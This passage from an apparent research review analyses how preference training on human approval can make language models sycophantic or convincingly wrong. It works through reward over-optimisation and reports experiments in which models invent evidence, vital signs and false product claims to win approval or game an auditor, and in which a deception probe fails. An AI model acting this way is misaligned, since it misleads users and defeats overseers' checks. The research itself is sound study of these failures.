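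Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings are skewed as well as noisy, so they don't cancel out as purely random non-attitudes would. In the dataset on harm, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This result shows that the verdict depends on whose ratings count, but not that the consistent raters were right. The link between consistency and severity could partly be an artefact of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they expect more trouble with value-laden questions. The knee question has elements of both. Whether exercise eases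 pain is a matter of evidence, but a rater may never have considered how to weigh another year of discomfort against an irreversible operation.

### Approval for agreeing with the user

Sharma and colleagues also studied what predicts approval in ordinary preference data, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, polite or authoritative. The researchers then fitted a formula similar to Bradley-Terry, in which each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning. On comparisons not used in the fitting, the formula predicted the human choice 71% of the time, about as well as a very large preference model trained on the same data.

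Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' approval, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised approval. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. These raters rewarded truth and agreement separately, so a truthful answer that contradicts the user gains approval for being true but loses approval for disagreeing.

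However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore rechecked the finding in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The researchers then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. They did this for HH-RLHF, votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

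| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference also appears where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally like it.

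The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters often favoured the more agreeable answer to a moral claim that the grader considered invalid. Voters there judge replies to their own messages, so someone who describes a quarrel with a sister has a stake in the verdict that a paid annotator lacks. This may explain part of the difference. Such users may not notice the effect on their judgement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

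Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users in the data are usually right, raters will have good reason to prefer answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on those preferences may still learn a general link between agreement and reward, which it could then apply when users are wrong.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Presentation affects approval too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated each feature's effect while holding constant the other measured features and the model that wrote the answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The increase was 8% for one standard deviation more length and 17% for one standard deviation more variety of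 vocabulary.

These effects are small for any one vote. An answer whose odds rise 11% from even has a 52.6% chance of winning. But strong optimisation can magnify a small advantage. If a reward model learned the effect of bold text, the idealised training formula with β at 0.1 would nearly triple the odds of the answer with more bold text.

Some of this probably reflects careless voting. The platform's own account, *compar:IA* (2026), says that some users may not read both answers properly and may rely on length, tone or formatting. The effect of bold text on the odds also fell from 16% to 3% in conversations longer than one turn. People who continue a conversation may pay more attention to content, though they may also differ from other voters in unrecorded ways.

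Bold text and length can also be signs of quality, since a well-organised answer often has headings and a complete one often needs more words. If voters' taste for them were only a bias, correcting for it should make the ranking of models agree better with tests of the models' abilities. Zilinskas and colleagues found no such improvement. The ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, was 0.72 before any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after correcting for every measured feature.

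The clinicians' choices are also hard to interpret. In Elhassan and colleagues' data, length, clarity and completeness together predicted those choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But the two sets of features overlapped heavily, and completeness is itself a good quality in medical advice. For example, an answer about a painful knee that also explains when surgery becomes the better option is longer because it contains more reasons.

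To separate presentation from content, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this by having a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair. On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models trained on human choices were more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

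The training data suggest how this happened. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon had a smaller advantage. These features often accompany substance in ordinary answers, so a rater can choose an answer for its substance while the reward model learns to score the list or jargon highly. The reward model can then acquire a systematic error that the raters did not make.

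AI raters may also exaggerate people's tastes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain and formatted versions of answers. In a small check on 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often.

A rater who cannot check every claim may reasonably use length or confidence as evidence. People who know a subject usually have more to say about it and say it more confidently, and those who are confidently wrong risk their reputations. Suppose that half of all answers are thorough, and that 70% of thorough answers are long but only 30% of superficial ones are. A long answer then has a 70% chance of being thorough, so it makes sense to favour length.

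Favoring long answers stops working if a model learns to write at length because length is rewarded. Once thorough and superficial answers are all long, a long answer has only the original 50% chance of being thorough. Confidence also stops being a useful sign if a model sounds equally sure whether or not its evidence is good. Raters who still approve such answers are judging as they did before, but length and confidence are no longer evidence about the quality of the reasons.

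## What optimisation does where approval and reasons diverge

Raters can reward good reasons and a confident manner at the same time, and a reward model fitted to their choices will then favour both. Whether training on that reward makes answers sounder depends on how strongly it favours each, how often soundness and confidence occur together in the answers a model can give, and how hard developers optimise. If training reaches the exact optimum, the earlier formula for an answer's new probability gives the result.

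### How training changes the mix of answers

Write λ for the optimisation pressure, which is 1 divided by β, the weight of the drift penalty. The formula is then

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(λr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward and Z is the average of exp(λr) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To follow a feature through training, write g for its value in an answer. For soundness, g is 1 if the answer is sound and 0 if it isn't, so the average of g is the share of sound answers. After training at pressure λ, that average is

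E_λ[g] = E_0[g × exp(λr)] / E_0[exp(λr)]

where E_0 is an average over the starting model's answers and E_λ an average over the trained model's. Differentiating the fraction with respect to λ gives

rate of change of E_λ[g] = E_λ[g × r] − E_λ[g] × E_λ[r]

The right-hand side is the covariance of g and r, which is positive when answers with more of the feature tend to have higher rewards. For a yes-or-no feature such as soundness, it equals

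share sound × share unsound × (average reward of sound answers − average reward of unsound answers)

More optimisation pressure increases soundness for as long as sound answers score higher on average than unsound ones. These averages are over the answers the model gives at that level of pressure. Training changes this mix of answers, so sound answers can lose an advantage they had at the start.

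The average reward never falls, because the covariance of reward with itself is a variance and can't be negative. Developers who watch only the reward will see steady improvement whether or not soundness improves.

### Sound answers that also convince

Suppose a model's answers to a question can be sound or unsound, and convincing or plain. An answer earns *a* points for being sound and 1 point for being convincing, and λ is 1. The value of *a* measures how strongly raters, and the reward model trained on their judgments, respond to soundness when answers are equally convincing.

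| Kind of answer | Reward | Starting share | Share after training, a = 2 | Share after training, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and convincing | a + 1 | 10% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Sound and plain | a | 30% | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| Unsound and convincing | 1 | 30% | 15.3% | 48.3% |
| Unsound and plain | 0 | 30% | 5.6% | 17.8% |

Each answer's weight is its starting share times exp(reward), and its new share is that weight divided by the total weight of all answers. The sound answers have a combined weight of exp(a) × (0.1e + 0.3), or about 0.572 × exp(a), and the unsound ones have a combined weight of 0.3e + 0.3, or about 1.115.

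With a = 2, soundness rises from 40% to 79%. With a = 0, when raters respond only to convincingness, it falls to 34%, because three quarters of the convincing answers were unsound before training. The break-even point is near a = 0.26. Training therefore improves soundness here if raters reward it a little more than a quarter as much as they reward convincingness, so they don't have to be good judges. This favours the inheritance argument.

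Whatever the value of a, though, the share of unsound answers that are convincing rises from 50% to 73%. The value of a has no effect because unsound answers get no reward for soundness and differ from one another only in convincingness. With a = 2, the trained model makes about a third as many errors as before, but a reader will find the remaining errors harder to recognise.

### Questions on which the most approved answer is unsound

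Sound advice for the woman with the painful knee may have to include a warning that nobody can predict how much her knee will improve with exercise. An answer with a promise of relief will seem more certain. So on some questions, every sound answer may be less convincing than the best unsound one.

Suppose that 40% of the starting answers are sound but unconvincing, 30% are convincing but unsound, and 30% are neither. Soundness earns 0.8 points and convincingness earns 1.

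| Pressure λ | Sound and plain | Unsound and convincing | Unsound and plain | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.62 |
| 1.4 | 45% | 44% | 11% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | under 1% | 0.93 |
| 10 | 15% | 85% | under 0.1% | 0.97 |

The share of sound answers rises to about 45% and then falls, dropping below its starting level near λ = 3.3. The covariance result explains the turning point. At the start, half of the unsound answers are convincing, so unsound answers earn 0.5 on average, while sound ones earn 0.8. Training first removes the unconvincing unsound answers, which nobody likes, and this raises the average reward of the unsound answers that remain. At λ = ln 4 (about 1.39), 80% of them are convincing and their average reward also reaches 0.8. Increasing λ further replaces sound answers with convincing unsound ones.

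Light optimisation passes the raters' sensitivity to reasons on to the model. When optimisation becomes heavy, the same raters and reward lead the model to exploit cases where approval doesn't track reasons. A developer can't find the turning point by looking at the reward, because the reward keeps rising after it.

As λ grows, almost all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward, because the odds between any two answers change by a factor of exp(λ × difference in reward). In the first example that answer is both sound and convincing, provided a is above zero. Even with a = 0.1, soundness first drops to about 33% but returns to 40% near λ = 7 and reaches 71% at λ = 20. In the second example the answer with the highest reward is unsound, so soundness falls towards zero. Lasting exploitation therefore requires a divergence, meaning a question on which the answer raters approve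 of most is not the one best supported by reasons.

An overall score can rise even as answers to such questions get worse. If 80% of a model's questions resemble the first example with a = 2 and 20% resemble the second, training at λ = 10 raises the overall share of sound answers from 40% to 83% but lowers the share in the second group from 40% to 15%.

The unsound answer doesn't have to be common at the start either. If it starts as one in a thousand answers and its reward is one point higher than that of every other answer, it makes up half of all answers at λ = 6.9. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, gives an example in which the worst of three answers starts at 2% and has the highest reward. Reward still tends to rise with quality across the starting model's answers, so a test on typical answers would make the reward look sound.

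*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) reports this problem in a medical task. A small model wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an AI auditor scored the notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs. In one appointment the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The model's note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented figures, and the auditor scored it 18 out of 18.

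Among the untrained model's notes, 1.6% contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers first tried to repair the auditor by revising its instructions using eight typical notes that a stronger AI model had assessed, but typical notes rarely contained this fault. After training against the revised auditor, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, although their completeness score from the original auditor had gone up.

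When the researchers instead chose the eight notes from outputs that optimisation was likely to favour, the figure was 1.0%. The stronger AI model also made the final assessments, without physicians, but invented numbers are fairly easy to check against a transcript. This is a direct failure of reason-tracking, because the invented numbers look like evidence but have no connection to the patient.

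### When training amplifies agreement with the user

Researchers can study divergences more easily where a user states a false belief, since they know which answer is right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the reweighting formula to such prompts, counting an answer as sycophantic if it endorses the user's mistake. Their first theorem gives the change on any one prompt at any pressure:

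agreement after training − agreement before = Cov_0(agreement, exp(λr)) / Z

The covariance over the starting model's answers is positive exactly when the average of exp(λr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, and this weight increases with λ. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards can therefore make training amplify agreement even if most agreeing answers score poorly.

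The second theorem covers weak training, where only ordinary averages matter. If agreeing answers have the higher average reward, agreement rises for every λ up to some unspecified threshold. The third theorem covers best-of-N selection, where the model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer's weight depends on its rank by reward, raised to the power N − 1. The theorem describes this selection exactly and doesn't assume that training reaches an optimum.

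Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to raters. To measure rater bias, they pair every agreeing answer with every correction, take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, and average the results. Their fourth theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under those conditions, the bias equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections. If raters are biased towards agreement, the reward is too, and weak training on it makes the model more sycophantic.

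Bias in this sense is different from winning most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are crude flattery that beats a correction 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But their log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.6 for the flattery, which average about −0.09, so very weak training reduces agreement by making the flattery less common. Once λ passes about 0.1, the increase in ordinary agreeing answers outweighs the loss of flattery, and agreement rises above its starting level. A result about weak training may therefore say little about training at the strengths developers use.

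Real choices don't fit Bradley-Terry exactly, and the fifth theorem allows for this by requiring a bias large enough to outweigh the reward model's error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement must exceed 0.33, or a preference for agreement about 58% of the time. With a smaller bias, the reward may still favour agreement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

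To see how often agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher reward, the researchers used factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

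The corrections scored higher on the other 60% to 70%, as a defender of the inheritance argument would hope. The figures are also imprecise, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and the agreeing ones may have scored higher partly because of their encouraging style. The reward models were small by the standards of leading companies.

The direction of the effect has better support. The researchers used one model's answers to sort prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction. They then applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers, using the same reward model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

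Shapira and colleagues add that training has little to amplify when the starting model is confident of the right answer. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that this protection fails under strong optimisation pressure when they applied the reweighting formula to a 27-billion-parameter model. The model answered trivia questions after a user had tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and it could choose only between that answer and the correct one. With a factual passage to rely on, it was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The researchers then calculated how training would change the model if the reward came from an AI judge instructed to favour agreement.

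| Pressure λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3% | 6% | 13% | 38% | 90% |

The formula gives a similar result if the judge scores the wrong answer about 0.7 points higher than the right one on every question. The numbers show that a lead with little effect at λ = 1 can overturn a confident model's answers at λ = 8. They aren't an estimate of how sycophantic deployed models are, because the researchers deliberately made the judge biased.

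Bias of this kind can also enter by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited which values went along with sycophancy, selected 20, and instructed AI judges to emphasise one value each. Many of the values were prosocial, and the audit most often linked them to emotional validation of the user. They then trained a model against each judge with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. In all 20 cases, the model endorsed users' mistakes more often than one trained against a judge that played down the same value, and the effect grew during training. Because the experiment used a single model and values chosen for their link to sycophancy, it shows that the bias can arise this way but not how common it is.

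As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on prompts where the user is wrong:

penalty = (1/λ) × ln(average exp(λr) of agreeing answers / average exp(λr) of corrections)

or zero if that is negative. They prove that this returns agreement to its starting level, and that among all models which agree no more than the starting model, it yields the one closest to the result of ordinary training. They have not tested the whole procedure in practice.

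The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a strongly trained model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes as well. Developers also have to know when the user is wrong. They can look this up for trivia, but for the woman with the painful knee they would have to know which of her beliefs about surgery are mistaken, and they can't learn that from the approval the penalty is meant to correct.

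### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call the general problem Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it in preference training. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised language models against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

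The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's own score continued to climb. Writing d for the square root of the KL drift from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

best-of-N selection: d × (u − v × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (u − v × ln d)

where u sets the initial gain and v the later loss. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = u/2v and has vanished at d = u/v. Since d is a square root, the peak comes at a quarter of the drift that wipes out the whole gain. The researchers settled on the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

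Reward models with more parameters or more data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount.

If the reward is true quality plus independent random error, selecting answers with high rewards partly selects for errors in their favour. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is error, but quality still rises with reward, so such error can't explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but not beyond the lengths found there. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating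 the reward.

Over-optimisation persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

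More recent work connects the safe amount of drift to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. In their theory, the largest possible gain from M comparisons and a drift of K is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and ln M)

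Drift beyond about ln M therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The experimental results closely matched the predicted dependence on data, even when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the choices. The returns diminish quickly. If the gain were strictly proportional to the predicted expression, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 11%.

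These curves all concern the step from rater to reward model. The gold model stands in for the rater, and its score is the truth by definition. In the second worked example, soundness collapses even though the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this further source of over-optimisation, where people choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Testing the step from reasons to rater requires experiments with human evaluators and questions whose answers are known.

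### What the drift penalty prevents

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, argues on theoretical grounds that the penalty limits the harm a wrong reward can do without correcting the reward. The paper adds that some recent large training runs omit the penalty. At least one of these used rule-based rewards, which are less exposed to raters' mistakes.

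Stopping early can help, and in the second worked example the best place to stop is near λ = 1.4. But the best stopping point differs between questions. At λ = 1.4, soundness in the first example, where a = 2, has reached 88% and would rise further with more pressure. Using a single penalty for all prompts therefore means losing some improvement on the questions raters judge well or allowing some exploitation on the others.

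How much the penalty can guarantee depends on the reward's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat reward as true quality plus error and consider errors that are occasionally enormous. If one answer in 100,000 is worthless but has a reward of 10,000, a model that gives such answers one time in 1,000 raises its average reward by almost 10 points, with a KL drift of only about 0.004. The penalty barely increases, and the model's other answers need not improve.

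Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme errors are rare enough and errors are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty produces models of higher and higher true quality, with no upper limit if quality itself has none. They examined two public reward models, whose scores seemed free of the dangerous extremes, but they think independence probably fails in practice. It fails in the second worked example, where the point for convincingness is the error and only unsound answers receive it.

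The penalty also does little to prevent ordinary mistakes. A model that always gives one particular answer has a drift of −ln p on that question, where p is the answer's starting probability. The drift is 13.8 for a bizarre output that started at one in a million, which is a strong deterrent, but only 1.2 for the convincing error in the second example, which started at 30%. Choosing the best of ten answers, a mild form of optimisation, has a drift of about 1.4, so a penalty loose enough to allow this on other questions would also allow the model to give the convincing error every time. If much of what people write about arthritic knees is confidently mistaken, the starting model will already make those mistakes often, and repeating them will add little drift.

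Developers can also collect fresh judgements as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total drift into k rounds adds v × d × ln k to the final score if the other quantities stay constant, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that retraining also slows over-optimisation with diminishing benefit in experiments.

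Fresh judgements correct a reward model that has misread the raters. They don't help if the raters find the unsound answer more convincing, because the raters will approve it again in every round. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Epistemic Traps*, using a different model, borrowed from economics, in which a learner cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. The learner can settle permanently into sycophancy, or keep alternating between sycophancy and honesty, because the feedback on its own answers never reveals this mistake.

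## Experiments on training for approval

To test whether approval training makes answers sounder, researchers have to measure soundness separately from approval. They have used answer keys, source texts and the results of users' decisions. Some experiments found that preference training made a model more truthful, and others found that it made a model's mistakes more convincing.

### Early gains in truthfulness

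OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 first on demonstrations written by people and then on raters' rankings of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to the TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

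The TruthfulQA result is the better evidence for the inheritance argument. A model trained only to continue text tends to repeat the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA's questions invite, and something in InstructGPT's later training made it do so less. It is hard to argue that the model would have answered these questions as well after learning from text alone.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval, though, because InstructGPT was also trained on the demonstrations, and a model can become more truthful by imitating careful writers. Both gains also came on tasks that raters are well placed to judge. Someone with the source text can check a summary for invented details, and careful people make few mistakes on TruthfulQA's questions. InstructGPT still made up facts, missed false premises in its instructions and gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. A rater who doesn't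 know the right answer may find little to mark down in a hedged reply.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a newer result in favour of preference training. The researchers compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One had learned only from text, and the other had also had preference training. They then gave both further training meant to make their answers more consistent. On average over five training methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8% in the text-only version and fell by 0.2% in the other. The paper concludes that preference training strongly protects against sycophancy. However, the two versions probably differ in other ways too, since developers usually train such models on example answers before they use preferences. The experiment also measured how well each version withstood the consistency training, not whether approval had made it truthful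 in the first place.

### Approval that rose without correctness

Wen and colleagues published contrary evidence in 2024. They examined whether preference training could make a model better at persuading people of wrong answers when nobody had tried to make it deceptive.

For the reading questions, they first trained Llama 2 7B, an earlier small open model, on 531 examples to choose an answer and argue for it. They then trained it against a general reward model, fitted to 38,716 choices by Chatbot Arena users, and in a separate run against a task-specific one, fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions. For programming, they used a coding model of similar size. They had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the coding model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitated how their raters checked programs.

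Raters then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
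| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. False approvals on these questions rose by 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points.

The other two columns make it possible to work out roughly where the extra approval went. If a rater approves one more wrong answer, approvals and errors both rise by one. If a rater approves one more right answer, approvals rise by one and errors fall by one. So if correctness stays constant,

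change in wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in errors) / 2

change in right answers approved = (change in approval − change in errors) / 2

On the programming task, wrong programs received all of the extra approval. With the general reward model, wrong answers received about 8.4 of the extra 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved about 11 points more wrong answers and 5 points fewer right ones. These figures are estimates, because correctness didn't stay exactly constant.

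The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after training.

Both the original and the trained reading model invented evidence, but the trained model did so more convincingly. On a question about the funding of open-access journals, the trained model invented a passage full of economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing. Raters noticed that the original model sometimes argued for one option and then for the other, whereas the trained model defended its wrong answer consistently.

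The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs than the original model. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58%. Raters could find the mistake in the original model's program because its parts were clearly separated. They could not follow the trained model's program, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

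Wen and colleagues also trained the same models with an accurate reward. The reading model earned a reward only when its choice matched the answer key, and the coding model only when its program passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than before. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made the errors more convincing.

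However, the accurate reward did not make the reading model better at giving reasons. Its explanations were often unconvincing, and raters tended to answer that they were unsure. The reward depended only on which option the model chose, so training did not favour good explanations. A model trained this way on medical questions might correctly tell the woman with the painful knee to try exercise, but not give her an argument she could assess.

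The researchers then tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained models. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector that works on deliberately trained deception will also detect errors that training for approval has made convincing.

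### The review of the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the published code, re-ran part of the experiment, and concluded that faults in the set-up may account for much of the effect.

Their most serious complaint concerns the reading questions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could score how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it against the text.

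The language model wasn't given enough of the story either. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the code cut them to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and in 86% to 88% of cases it judged that they lacked enough information to settle the question. In their re-run, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original model had already chosen B in 88.5% of cases.

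The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model might write dense, hard-to-read programs just to fit within that limit. The original paper mentioned none of these restrictions and described its training as standard.

Using the original code, Chandna and colleagues got a result similar to the original, with reward rising while accuracy fell somewhat. They then gave both the language model and the general reward model the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

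As a check, they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The original pattern disappeared even with the text missing, which complicates their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference, but the experiments did not test these separately. Each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days, which limited how many variations they could try.

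They also did not repeat the human study. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody asked raters whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first worked example on optimisation, training removed most errors, but the ones that remained were harder to recognise. The review therefore gives good reason to doubt that preference training fails to improve correctness on these questions, but weaker reason to doubt that it makes wrong answers more persuasive.

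The corrected experiment covered only one of the three original runs. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it was never given the stories either. They were less critical of the programming result and said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it.

They also accept the general concern that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they think this has already happened in commercial systems tuned on users' feedback. They think the risk is plausible for future models trained on paid raters' judgements too. But they object that the original experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training. Fluri later co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many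 studies of misaligned models need stronger evidence before anyone bases important safety decisions on them.

The original researchers replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They had withheld the stories to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and they said that training software often shortens inputs. They still called the deception unintended, because they had never told the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception.

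This defends the experiment as a study of poor supervision, but the raters could at least consult the story for three minutes, while the reward models had no access to it. In the earlier research the team cited as a precedent, judges also lacked the full story, but they had a tool for checking whether quotations were genuine. This experiment had no such tool, so inventing a quotation carried no penalty.

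In the inheritance argument, the story represents the reasons. A reward model without the story can't respond to those reasons, even if it learned from the choices of sensible raters. Consistent with this, correctness improved when Wen and colleagues took the reward from the answer key, and when Chandna and colleagues gave both the reward model and the language model the full story. The original set-up is still relevant to cases where raters lack the facts. For example, someone comparing two answers about a painful knee usually hasn't seen the X-ray.

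### Claims that stop depending on the facts

A direct test of reason-tracking changes one relevant fact and keeps everything else the same. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated shopping in *Machine Bullshit*. A user asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The user sees only the prices, while the assistant has a table describing the products.

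For each of 1,200 situations, the researchers made three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. They varied the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. They then compared small Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction, before a purchase could show whether the advice was good.

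The table gives the share of answers in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

| Information given to the model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, switching from a product that had the feature to one that lacked it lowered the rate of positive claims by 76 percentage points. After training, the same switch lowered it by 30 points, so the model's claims still depended on the facts, but much less. The share of relevant cases in which its answers acknowledged a lack of information fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

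If the three situations are equally common, a product has the feature a third of the time. Before training, a positive claim from the assistant raised that probability to 73%. After training, a positive claim raised it to only 39%, so it gave customers almost no evidence that the product had the feature.

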